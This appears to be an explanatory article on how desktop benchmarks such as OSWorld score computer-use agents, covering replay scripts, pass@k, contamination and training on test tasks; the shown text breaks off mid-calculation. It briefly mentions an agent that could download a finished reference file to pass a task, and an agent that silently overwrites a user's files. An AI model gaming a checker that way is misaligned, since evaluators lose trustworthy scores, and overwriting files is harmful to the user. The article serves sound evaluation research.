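# Robustness of computer-use agents to benchmark variants and overfitting to test sets

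## How desktop benchmarks test computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its ordinary interface, reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands until it has finished a task. Developers compare these agents by success rate, the share of tasks in a fixed public set that a checking script marks as completed. The best-known set is *OSWorld*, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 369 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, such as updating a bookkeeping sheet or deleting a shop's cookies from the browser. The highest success rate was about 12% in 2024 and about 90% in the summer of 2026.

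Agents have clearly become better at using computers, but they may also have adapted to the particular tasks in these benchmarks. A single success rate does not separate the two effects, so researchers repair, perturb or replace the tasks and measure how much the scores change.

### One step of an agent

At each step, the agent receives the instruction and an observation of the machine. In OSWorld, the observation is a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured text listing of the windows, buttons and labels on the screen), or both. The agent responds with an action written as a line of Python. For example, `click(300, 540, button='right')` right-clicks at one pixel, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'alt', 't')` presses a key combination. Three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, let the agent pause, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. The machine carries out each action and returns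 a new observation until the agent issues DONE or FAIL or reaches a step limit. Xie and colleagues set that limit at 15 steps; most recent results use 100. An attempt at a task is called a rollout, and the recorded sequence of screens and actions is its trajectory.

Xie and colleagues write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine has a full state $s_t$, including much that no screenshot shows. The agent gets only an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, which moves the machine to $s_{t+1}$. The reward comes at the final step. It is 1, or a fraction for a partly finished job, if the state of the machine meets the goal, and otherwise 0. An agent also earns the reward by correctly declaring failure on an impossible task, and 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible on purpose, usually because a real user once asked for a feature that the program lacks. (So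 an agent that answered FAIL to everything would score 8.1%, two thirds of what the best model managed in 2024.)

To run this loop, a model needs software around it, called a scaffold, which supplies the prompt, the tools, the memory of earlier steps and the format for actions. For example, a copy of the tasks on Hugging Face, set up for the evaluation platform HUD, comes with a prompt that forbids the model to ask for confirmation and gives it 200 steps. Other scaffolds add a second model that finds the right spot to click, or let the agent run its own programs.

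An agent's score can depend as much on its scaffold as on its model. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results on the repaired edition of OSWorld, lists OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% with 100 steps and at 56.0% inside a scaffold called Agent S2.5. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) kept the tasks unchanged but gave agents 158 ready-made tools in addition to the 11 basic mouse and keyboard operations, and o3's score with 15 steps rose from 8.3% to 20.4%. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that a failure may come from how the model reads the screen, how the scaffold manages its context, or the environment.

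### One task taken apart

One OSWorld task tells the agent, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent gets this instruction and a virtual machine, an Ubuntu Linux computer simulated in software. Testers can restore the machine to a saved snapshot, so every attempt can begin from the same state. The research group Epoch AI shows the task's start state in its review of the benchmark, with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint.

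A setup script produces that state. Each task is a small text file whose `config` field lists the commands to run before the agent begins. Another field names a machine snapshot with the right software, but OSWorld's documentation now marks it as deprecated in favour of the script. A neighbouring Impress task, which asks for a note on page 2 and a bold title, is typical. Its setup script downloads a presentation to the desktop and opens it. When the agent stops, a second script brings the Impress window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so the agent's edits are saved even if it forgot to save them. A function called `compare_pptx_files` then compares the presentation from the virtual machine with a finished reference copy. The slide-duplication task presumably works similarly.

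The checker inspects only the end state, so the agent can right-click in the slide panel, use a menu or edit the file with a Python script, as long as the resulting file is correct. If the last two slides are A and B, the instruction does not specify whether the result should be A, B, A, B or A, A, B, B, and a comparison with one reference file accepts only one of these. Task files can list several acceptable outcomes joined by "or", but only those the annotator thought of. Jia and colleagues show an agent working on what appears to be the same task, with a longer instruction that specifies the order A, B, A, B.

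Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the set of 369 tasks. It has 302 distinct start states and 134 evaluation functions, and 101 of the tasks involve more than one application.

Many OSWorld results cover only 361 of the benchmark's 369 tasks. The other eight need Google Drive, and their setup can fail when the machine's IP address changes or when Google restricts access. On XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the maintainers say testers may configure these eight by hand or leave them out, but should state which they did. The choice changes a score only slightly. An agent that scores 80% on the 361 tasks would score between 78.3% and 80.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other eight.

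### Scores from 2024 to August 2026

In the original OSWorld study, the best model scored 12.24% and people scored 72.36%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which launched the repaired edition of the benchmark, reports that the best system by July 2025 was CoACT-1, a scaffold that mixes mouse actions with code, at 60.76%. The rise from 12% to 61% therefore reflects some repairs to the test as well as better agents.

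Results on the verified board come either from XLANG Lab's own runs or from monitoring data and trajectories supplied by institutions it trusts. As of 7 August 2026, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a full agent system, led at 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came second at 86.0% and first among models that use only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The board records whether a system could act through code and whether it attempted each task several times and chose among the attempts. All the results below were obtained with a limit of 100 steps.

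| System | Date on the board | Success rate | Code actions | Several rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | December 2025 | 72.6% | yes | yes (10) |
| HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 74.5% | yes | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% | no | no |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 80.4% | no | no |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 81.5% | yes | no |
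| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | 90.2% | yes | no |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | no | no |

The date when agents passed the human figure depends on these columns. They passed it in December 2025 with ten rollouts per task, in February 2026 with one rollout and code actions, and in April 2026 with one rollout and no code actions. Using ten rollouts instead of one raised the score of Agent S3 with GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9%. A scaffold with code actions can raise scores more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, though the leaderboard does not show how much of that gain came from the code.

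Code helps because many OSWorld tasks can be done partly or entirely with it. Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended clicking in about another 30%. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value above it, which is tedious with a mouse but takes only a few lines of Python.

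The human baseline is also an imperfect comparison. The testers were college students, some of whom probably had to learn programs such as GIMP as they went, and their median time was about two minutes a task. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why the testers failed 28% of the tasks, but Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have since been fixed, but XLANG Lab kept the original study's 72% human score when it launched the repaired edition. Comparing the agent's 90.2% with the human 72.36% therefore compares results on repaired tasks with results on unrepaired ones, and people would probably have done better on the new edition.

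### Verified versions, perturbed variants and new task sets

A verified version of a benchmark keeps the tasks and fixes their faults. The main example is OSWorld-Verified, which was made over about two months in response to some 300 reported problems. The same agent may score higher on a verified version because the checker now accepts correct rollouts that it used to reject, or lower because a stricter checker rejects sloppy work that used to pass. Epoch AI therefore warns that continual repairs can give a false appearance of progress over time.

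A perturbed variant keeps the goals and changes the conditions, such as the layout, colour theme, instruction wording or number of interruptions. Pillai and colleagues cite AgentHijack, which runs OSWorld tasks under nine disturbances, including pop-ups, altered screen resolutions and competing applications. A drop in score may mean that the agent depended on some detail of the familiar screen, or that the task became harder for anyone. For example, a pop-up takes at least one action to dismiss, so under a tight step limit some rollouts will fail because they run out of steps.

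A new task set replaces the tasks altogether, and low scores on one are the easiest to misread as overfitting. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page gives a skilled person's median time per task as roughly 1.6 hours. In July 2026, when the leading agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, the best configuration completed 20.6% of the new set in full. The new tasks take a person about fifty times as long as the earlier ones, which would lower the score even of an agent that had never seen an OSWorld task.

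OSWorld-MCP doesn't fit this scheme because it keeps OSWorld's tasks but adds tools. A change in score there mostly reflects the tools and how well the agent uses them.

### Contamination, overfitting, robustness and the generalisation gap

Contamination occurs when test tasks, answers or solutions appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. OSWorld is exposed to both kinds because its task files and reference files are public and its virtual machines are connected to the internet. An agent could in principle download a finished presentation instead of making it. Epoch AI knew of no case of this when it wrote its review, and rated the contamination risk as medium.

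An agent has overfitted to a test set when its gains on those tasks do not carry over to comparable new ones. Overfitting often results from contamination but can happen without it. A developer who tries forty prompts on the 361 public tasks and keeps the best one has fitted the scaffold to those tasks, even if none of them was in the training data. Contamination can also be harmless if the leaked material was too slight or garbled for the model to learn from it.

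Robustness is how well an agent maintains its success rate when the conditions change but the goals stay the same. An agent can be fragile without having overfitted. For example, an agent that has never handled pop-ups well will do badly when they are added to the desktop, whether or not it has encountered the tasks before.

The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss:

$$G = S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{new}}$$

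Here $S_{\text{familiar}}$ is the agent's success rate on the familiar test, and $S_{\text{new}}$ is its success rate on comparable tasks or conditions that are new to it. An agent that scores 80% on the first and 65% on the second has a gap of 15 percentage points.

$G$ is a simple difference between two scores, but it is hard to measure because the two test sets must be comparable. The best score on OSWorld 2.0 is around 70 points lower than the best on OSWorld-Verified, mostly because its tasks are longer. Ideally, two sets would count as comparable if an agent with no exposure to either did equally well on both, but such an agent is hard to find when one of the sets has been on the public web since April 2024. In practice, the people who build a new set try to match the old one in its applications, the number of steps, the clarity of the instructions and the strictness of the checkers.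 Any remaining differences between the sets also affect $G$.

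## Why a fixed start state lets memorised actions succeed

OSWorld resets the machine before every rollout, so the slide-duplication task always opens with the last two slides at the same spot in the side panel. An agent that has once found a working series of clicks could repeat it without looking at the screen and pass the checker again. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tried this on whole benchmarks in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. On OSWorld, a script that never looks at the screen scored as high as the frontier model whose actions it copied.

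### The replay experiment

D'Oro and colleagues first ran a frontier model on each benchmark and kept the actions from one successful rollout of every task it solved. They put these recordings into a script they call a replay agent. Given a task, the script issues the recorded clicks, taps and keystrokes in their original order. It takes no screenshots, runs no model and is about 1 MB. Spread over OSWorld's 369 tasks, that would be a little under 3 KB per task, which is enough for dozens of commands.

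Replay agents, which repeat recorded actions, were tested on OSWorld, on MobileWorld (201 tasks on an Android phone) and on DigiWorld. DigiWorld, an Android benchmark built by the researchers who ran the tests, changes the data, colours and opening screen from run to run. The recordings came from the strongest frontier model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Replay agent's success rate |
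|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

D'Oro and colleagues write that the script outperforms the frontier model, but on OSWorld the difference is half a percentage point, or about two tasks. Repeated runs of a single agent vary by about as much. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 70.27% with a spread of 0.70 points across two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld. So the script and the model perform about equally on OSWorld, even though the script can't see the screen.

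The gap on MobileWorld is larger, at 8.8 points or about eight tasks, but it was measured on fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks. D'Oro and colleagues left out 40 tasks that need outside cloud services, 57 that rely on two unstable chat and social media servers, and 8 shopping tasks that failed for every model because of a fault in the app. These exclusions are sensible, but they probably also helped the script, since outside services and unstable servers would be likely to make recorded actions fail.

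On DigiWorld, the replay agent could still do simple navigation, such as opening the contacts list or logging out, where the button stays in the same place whatever else changes. It failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering data.

### Why replay success equals pass@k

Suppose a computer is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If a task also has a fixed start state $s_0$, a recorded sequence of actions will take the computer through the same states every time. The checker inspects the final state, so a recording that passed once will always pass.

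Now let the source agent attempt a task $k$ times, independently, with probability $p$ of success each time. The chance that all $k$ rollouts fail is $(1-p)^k$. In every other case there is at least one success to record, and the replay agent will then solve the task for certain. Its probability of success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

This is also the definition of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds. Averaging over $N$ tasks, with success probability $p_i$ on task $i$, gives the general result:

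$$\mathbb{E}[\text{replay success rate}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] = \text{pass@}k \text{ of the source agent}.$$

The expectation is there because the script depends on which of the source agent's rollouts happened to succeed. Building the script twice may produce recordings for slightly different sets of tasks.

Take three tasks on which the source agent succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its success rate is the average of these, 50%. With five rollouts per task, the chances of getting at least one success are:

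- $1-0.1^5 \approx 1.000$ for the first task
- $1-0.5^5 \approx 0.969$ for the second
- $1-0.9^5 \approx 0.410$ for the third

The average is about 0.793, so a replay agent built from five rollouts would score about 79% on tasks where its source scores 50%. The replay agent scores higher because it keeps the source's successes and discards the failures, not because it has any skill the source lacks.

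In a deterministic environment, the replay agent's expected score is at least as high as the source's. The source fails a task with probability $q = 1-p$. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, $q^k$ is at most $q$, so the replay agent's success probability, $1-q^k$, is at least $p$. With two or more rollouts, the replay agent's expected score is strictly higher if the source solves at least one task only some of the time.

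D'Oro and colleagues also conclude that an agent with any chance of success on every task can, with enough rollouts, supply recordings for nearly the whole benchmark, because $(1-p)^k$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows if $p$ is above zero. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 rollouts when $p$ is 0.1 and about 300 when $p$ is 0.01. Tasks that the source agent can never solve stay unsolved, but the script can pass OSWorld's 30 deliberately impossible tasks by declaring failure.

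D'Oro (2026), in a talk with the same title as the study, called the replay agent's success a "weird but maybe trivial phenomenon". The proof is indeed short, but it is useful in practice because it shows that a pass@k figure for a fixed, deterministic benchmark is also a score that a blind script could achieve.

### How deterministic a desktop really is

A real desktop doesn't quite meet the assumption. If a program takes a second longer than usual to open, a recorded click may land before the button appears. On a live website, the button may have moved since the recording. D'Oro and colleagues class OSWorld as independent of the live internet, which doesn't seem entirely accurate because eight of its tasks need Google Drive.

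Bang and colleagues give an idea of how often recordings fail. They were studying whether agents can undo their own mistakes, and needed rollouts that would play out the same way each time. So they replayed recorded action sequences three times each, on OSWorld and on a Windows benchmark called WindowsAgentArena, and kept a recording only if it passed all three times. They waited ten seconds after each action for the screen to settle and left out tasks that needed Google Drive or a proxy server. On average, 64.4% of the recordings survived. On OSWorld, the figure was between 69% and 74% for four of the five agents but only 18% for the fifth, a small model called UI-TARS-1.5-7B. (These are shares of steps sampled from the recordings, so longer rollouts count for more.)

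Requiring three passes in a row is stricter than the test used for D'Oro's script. If replays fail independently, a 70% chance of passing three times corresponds to about an 89% chance of passing once. Independence is doubtful, since some recordings are probably much more fragile than others, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much the three-pass requirement lowers the success rate.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, tested three open models on OSWorld, running each three times with random sampling switched off. If the models and the desktop had been deterministic, each task would have had the same result every time. Instead, OpenCUA had an average success rate of 25.9% but solved only 18.0% of the tasks on all three runs, and the other two models showed similar gaps. Small differences in timing or in the screenshot can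 lead an agent to take different actions. A replay agent ignores the screenshot, so it is affected only by differences that change what its actions do.

The formula is easy to adjust for this. If a recording passes with probability $r$ when replayed, the replay agent solves the task with probability

$$r\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

With $r = 0.89$, the replay agent's score on the three example tasks falls from 79% to about 71%. It now does very slightly worse than its source agent on the easiest task, where the source agent hardly needed a recording, but still does much better on the other two.

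This makes the OSWorld result harder to interpret than the theorem suggests. D'Oro and colleagues don't report how many rollouts they used to build the script. The script could match the source's score with one rollout per task and nearly perfect replay, or with several rollouts per task and recordings that sometimes fail. The experiment confirms that most recordings on OSWorld can be replayed, but it doesn't test whether the replay score exactly equals pass@k.

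### Why pass@k suits code but not computer use

The metric became popular through work on models that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had OpenAI's Codex models complete 164 short Python functions and checked them with unit tests. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when it had 100 samples and at least one had to pass.

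Chen and colleagues also worked out how to estimate pass@k without bias. Generate $n$ samples for a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. Then compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ samples contains at least one of these:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For example, if one of ten samples succeeds, a random five of them will include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into $1-(1-p)^5$ would give 0.41, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

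For code, the metric describes something a programmer can do. The candidates are separate pieces of text, so the programmer can run each one in isolation, delete those that fail the tests and use one that passes. The failed candidates do no harm. This requires tests, and Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best sample. When they instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, the success rate was 44.5% rather than 77.5%.

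A computer-use agent's rollout is different because the attempt changes the computer. If the agent emails the wrong person on its first attempt and the right person on its second, the task counts as a success under pass@2, but the first email has still gone out. Bang and colleagues mention an agent that tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A benchmark can restore its virtual machine after such a rollout, but there's often no way to reset the user's own machine or a company's live website. The user also has no checker, so if one of ten attempts went well, somebody would have to find out which.

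The same agent can look strong or weak depending on how its repeated runs are scored. In the example above, the chance that all five rollouts succeed is 59% for the first task, 3.1% for the second and practically zero for the third. The average across the three tasks is about 21%, compared with a single-attempt success rate of 50% and a pass@5 of 79%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar spread in a real agent, Agent S3 with GPT-5, which solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. It solved the other 42% or so in some runs but not others, and a replay agent would do better than it on these tasks.

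Agent S3 can also choose among its own rollouts without access to the checker's result. With GPT-5, choosing from ten rollouts raised its leaderboard score by about seven points. If those runs are comparable with the ones behind the 78%, the agent's choices achieved roughly half the gain that perfect choices would have.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k is fundamentally inappropriate for computer use and that evaluators should report success on a single attempt. They are right when the claim is about how an agent will perform in use. But pass@k misleads only when readers take it for a success rate, and it is still useful in research. A developer may want to know whether a model ever finds a solution, for instance before training it to find that solution more often. Bang and colleagues use a similar measure, success within five continuations, to estimate what an agent could achieve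 if it could return to an earlier state after a mistake.

Replay is a reasonable way to get work done, since much office work repeats the same steps with different data. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a successful procedure and reuses it, which cut the median token cost of repeated tasks by more than 90% and the median time by about 60%. But the system does look at the screen, and finds each button again by matching a stored picture of it. The researchers ran the second pass at a different screen resolution so that copied coordinates would miss.

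### What the result implies about frontier models

A script that can't see got the same score on OSWorld as a model that can. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent is working out what to do or repeating a memorised sequence. D'Oro and colleagues make a stronger claim, that static benchmarks largely measure whether the right action sequence is known. This goes further than their evidence, which shows that memory would be enough for a high score but not how much frontier models rely on it.

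The recordings exist only because Claude Opus 4.6 first solved the tasks. It may have done so by reading the screen, by recalling something from training, or by both. On DigiWorld, where conditions change, Claude scored 45.7% and the replay agent scored 6.9%, so Claude can use a phone without a memorised sequence. But DigiWorld has different tasks on a different kind of device, so its 45.7% can't be used to estimate how much of the 70.6% on OSWorld came from skill.

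An agent that can see the screen can also benefit from memory. *DeltaReplay* (2026) describes a phone agent that consults records of earlier rollouts while it works. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark that fills its tasks with new names, numbers and dates, the agent used the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Its success rate rose from 80.0% to 90.0% when the records included the same task, and from 63.6% to 86.4% when they included another task from the same template. This agent was openly given its records, but a model that had met similar records in training might gain in the same way, and nobody could tell from the score.

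Researchers ran into the same problem with video games about a decade ago. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing learning agents, started each game in the same state and had no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which searched for good action sequences and repeated the best one it had found. An earlier study had reported that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then made the games "sticky", with a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the game Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a neural network that learned to play from the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

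Learning agents memorised too. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 simple games with the levels always in the same order. The agents got good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. In a separate experiment, agents needed as many as 10,000 different training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

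These were small networks trained directly on the levels in question, often for hundreds of millions of steps, so the numbers don't carry over to frontier models. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) may be more relevant. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 10 and 10,000 mazes. The best agents reached the maximum reward on their training mazes whatever the size of the set, but those trained on only 10 did badly on new mazes. The researchers then assigned rewards to the objects in the mazes at random, leaving no general rule to learn, and agents with small training sets still got near-perfect scores by memorising the mazes.

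Sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably expose this memorisation. Unlike the Brute, the maze agents could see where they were, so they could recover from a disturbance and continue with what they had memorised. A desktop agent might do the same. Moving a window by fifty pixels would break a replay script, but a model that remembered which menu solves a particular OSWorld task would find the menu in its new place.

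## How test material enters training and tuning

One OSWorld task asks the agent to make LibreOffice save documents automatically every three minutes. The setting is under Tools > Options > Load/Save > General, and an agent that already knows this has to search far less. It may have learned where the setting is from a LibreOffice manual, from a published solution to this task, or by practising this task or a similar one. Any of these can raise its OSWorld score, but they differ in how much they help with other tasks.

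### Public tasks, solutions and recordings

Language models first learn from huge collections of text and code, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. OSWorld's files have been on the web since April 2024, so they may well be in these collections. A model trained on the file for the auto-save task would learn the instruction, the setup commands and what the checker tests for, but not which buttons to click. The reference documents are less likely to be included. A PowerPoint file, for example, is a compressed archive, so a developer collecting plain text would probably skip it.

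Recordings of agents at work are more useful to learn from, and many are public. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed recordings of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, including 57 from OSWorld, without running any agents themselves. The recordings show the screens, the actions and the agent's reasoning. The published runs presumably also include successes, each of which is a worked solution to a test task.

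The solution to the auto-save task also appears in plain words in two papers. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the menu route in its discussion of an agent that found it. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints a stronger model's advice on the same task, including the name of the checkbox. Researchers can hardly discuss a public benchmark without publishing such details, which may end up in the pretraining data of future models.

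### Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own tasks

A developer can also train a model on OSWorld directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from a reward for each attempt. OSWorld's checkers supply the reward automatically, which is convenient because desktop tasks with working checkers are scarce.

The studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), or build on it. The model typically makes eight attempts at a task, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. The method then compares each attempt with the group:

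$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive $A_i$ and less likely if they come from attempts with a negative one. If two of the eight attempts pass, each success gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Researchers therefore prefer to train on tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

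The reward comes from the same checker that later grades the test. A model that practises the slide-duplication task could learn both how to copy slides and which of the two possible slide orders the checker accepts.

In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 32 OSWorld tasks. They took the tasks from the benchmark because they lacked other data, following an earlier method called ARPO. Training reward rose steadily, but validation accuracy hardly moved. The researchers plot the two separately and report no combined score, so the training tasks don't inflate a headline figure. They suspect that OSWorld is too hard for Qwen3-8B and that what it learned didn't carry over to other tasks.

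Two later studies report headline scores that include the tasks used for training, though both also give separate results for the training and held-out tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, trained a model on 128 tasks of OSWorld-Verified and kept the other 241 for testing. Their headline result, a rise from 22.9% to 32.1%, covers all 369 tasks. Du and colleagues trained on 222 tasks and held out 139 that use the Chrome browser or involve several applications. Their headline results were 39.8% and 47.9% for two different models.

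| Study | Model and training | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, before training | 55.1% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| | with GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% | 23.6% |
| | with LUFFY | 65.4% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| | with BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% | 32.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before training | 40.5% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| | with GRPO | 48.2% | 21.6% | 37.9% |
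| | with ComputerSD | 47.5% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| | EvoCUA-8B, before training | 47.3% | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| | with GRPO | 52.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| | with ComputerSD | 55.7% | 35.4% | 47.9% |

BEPA, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, starts from recordings of a stronger agent successfully completing OSWorld tasks. GPT-4o condenses each recording into a plan, and the small model attempts the task with the plan in its prompt. BEPA stores the successful attempts. If all eight attempts at a task fail during training, BEPA replaces one of them with a stored success so the model has something to learn from. When the model later succeeds unaided, that attempt replaces the stored one. LUFFY, an earlier method, uses the stronger agent's recordings with little changed beyond their format.

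LUFFY's score on all tasks rose slightly, from 22.9% to 24.1%, which could be chance. But on the unseen tasks, which the model hadn't practised in training, its success rate fell from 5.7% to 2.2%, or from about 14 tasks to 5. The combined score alone wouldn't show this decline.

With BEPA, the model solved about 34 more tasks overall. Of these, 23 were training tasks, which make up only about a third of the benchmark. BEPA also helped with unseen tasks, raising the number solved from about 14 to 25.

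Most of the difference between BEPA's 73.2% on the training set and 10.3% on the held-out set comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the tasks, rather than from overfitting. They identified 150 tasks that either the stronger agent or the untrained model had solved. They put 120 of these in the training set, along with 8 others. The held-out set received the remaining 30 and 211 tasks that neither had solved. The model therefore scored 49 percentage points higher on the training set than on the held-out set before this training began. The change in the score on each set is better evidence about generalisation than the difference between the two scores.

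Du and colleagues' split allows an easier comparison because the untrained models already solved a fair share of the held-out tasks. GRPO raised the two models' success rates on the training tasks by 7.7 and 4.9 points but lowered both models' rates on the unseen tasks by 1.4 points. That is only about two tasks out of 139, so it's weak evidence of harm. Improvement on the unseen tasks was possible, since Du and colleagues' own method, ComputerSD, gained 4.5 and 3.8 points on them. ComputerSD uses a second model that looks at the screen before and after each action, rates the action and gives advice. GRPO's gains weren't limited to the training tasks, since it also raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score on a Windows benchmark by 4.1 points.

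In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the same 222 OSWorld tasks for training and evaluation. Their method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 42.7% to 50.0%, while GRPO raised it to 47.2%. Comparing the two methods is reasonable because both trained the model on the same tasks. The same table lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 47.3%, but comparing the trained model with Claude is unfair unless Claude was also trained on these tasks.

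Gu and colleagues' main results include no unseen tasks, but Du and colleagues' results suggest how Gu and colleagues' model might have performed on them. Both groups excluded Chrome and multi-application tasks and were left with 222 tasks, so they probably trained on the same set. They also started from the same model and got similar results with GRPO. In Du and colleagues' experiment, GRPO improved performance on the 222 tasks but not on the other 139.

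### Practice on similar tasks

Some researchers keep their training and test tasks separate. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports results only on OSWorld tasks that were not used for training demonstrations. Wei and colleagues do the same, although their training data also starts from OSWorld.

The researchers collected one good solution for each of 117 OSWorld tasks. GPT-5.1 picked three to five points in each solution, such as when a new window or panel had just opened, and proposed new tasks starting from those points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the new tasks. Together with a smaller Windows set, this produced 1,777 successful recordings. The researchers then used task ID numbers to exclude the 117 original tasks from the test.

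Training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 1,000 of the recordings raised its success rate on the remaining OSWorld tasks from 16.8% to 20.6%. The published percentages fit a test set of 214 tasks, so the gain is eight tasks.

A model trained on these recordings solved the auto-save task, which was in the test. Wei and colleagues attribute this to deliberately branching off from screens such as LibreOffice's Options dialog, which leads to many different settings. The model had therefore practised reaching the right dialog for other tasks. It learned a skill that would be useful to anyone with LibreOffice but might not help with another office program. A test that uses the same applications as the training data can't show whether it does.

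Excluding tasks by ID can also leave near-copies in the training data. A training task that asks the agent to save every five minutes would have a different ID from the three-minute task, but its solution would differ by only one digit. Such near-copies can help an agent a lot, as they did for the phone agent in *DeltaReplay*. Some OSWorld tasks also share a start state, so a random split will probably put tasks with the same opening screen in both the training and held-out sets. Du and colleagues' split by application reduces this problem, but a held-out task that combines several applications may still use some from the training set.

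Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentScore*, trained on no OSWorld tasks. They used 398,828 steps from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, to train a small model that rates possible actions. At each step, Agent S3 proposed three actions and the small model chose one. This raised Agent S3's OSWorld success rate from 45.2% to 52.1%. The researchers state that AgentNet contains none of OSWorld's tasks, system images or application configurations.

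AgentNet does cover the same applications, since Wei and colleagues selected demonstrations from it that matched the applications in their test. After training on those demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.4%, completing one task fewer than before. Practice with the right applications therefore does not guarantee a higher score. Leaked tasks are also a less plausible explanation for IntentScore's gain than for the gains from training on OSWorld itself, though similar tasks could still have contributed.

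### Choosing scaffolds and checkpoints by the test score

Developers can also overfit to a benchmark by trying several scaffolds and keeping the one with the best score. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) adds a command line and a file editor to a scaffold from the official OSWorld repository, which lets the model change text and data files without opening a program. The purpose was efficiency, but another team could add and remove tools until the score stopped rising.

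Test material can also influence the choice of a model. During training, developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Gu and colleagues trained for up to 50 rounds and reported the checkpoint that did best in the evaluation. The untrained model had only one version to test, so this choice probably makes the gain from training look somewhat larger than it is.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a developer tries 40 prompts on 361 tasks, and that the prompts are equally good in general. On 289 tasks, the result is the same whichever prompt the agent gets. On the other 72, each prompt has an even chance of success. The number of tasks solved then has a standard deviation of

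$$\sqrt{72 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 4.2.$$

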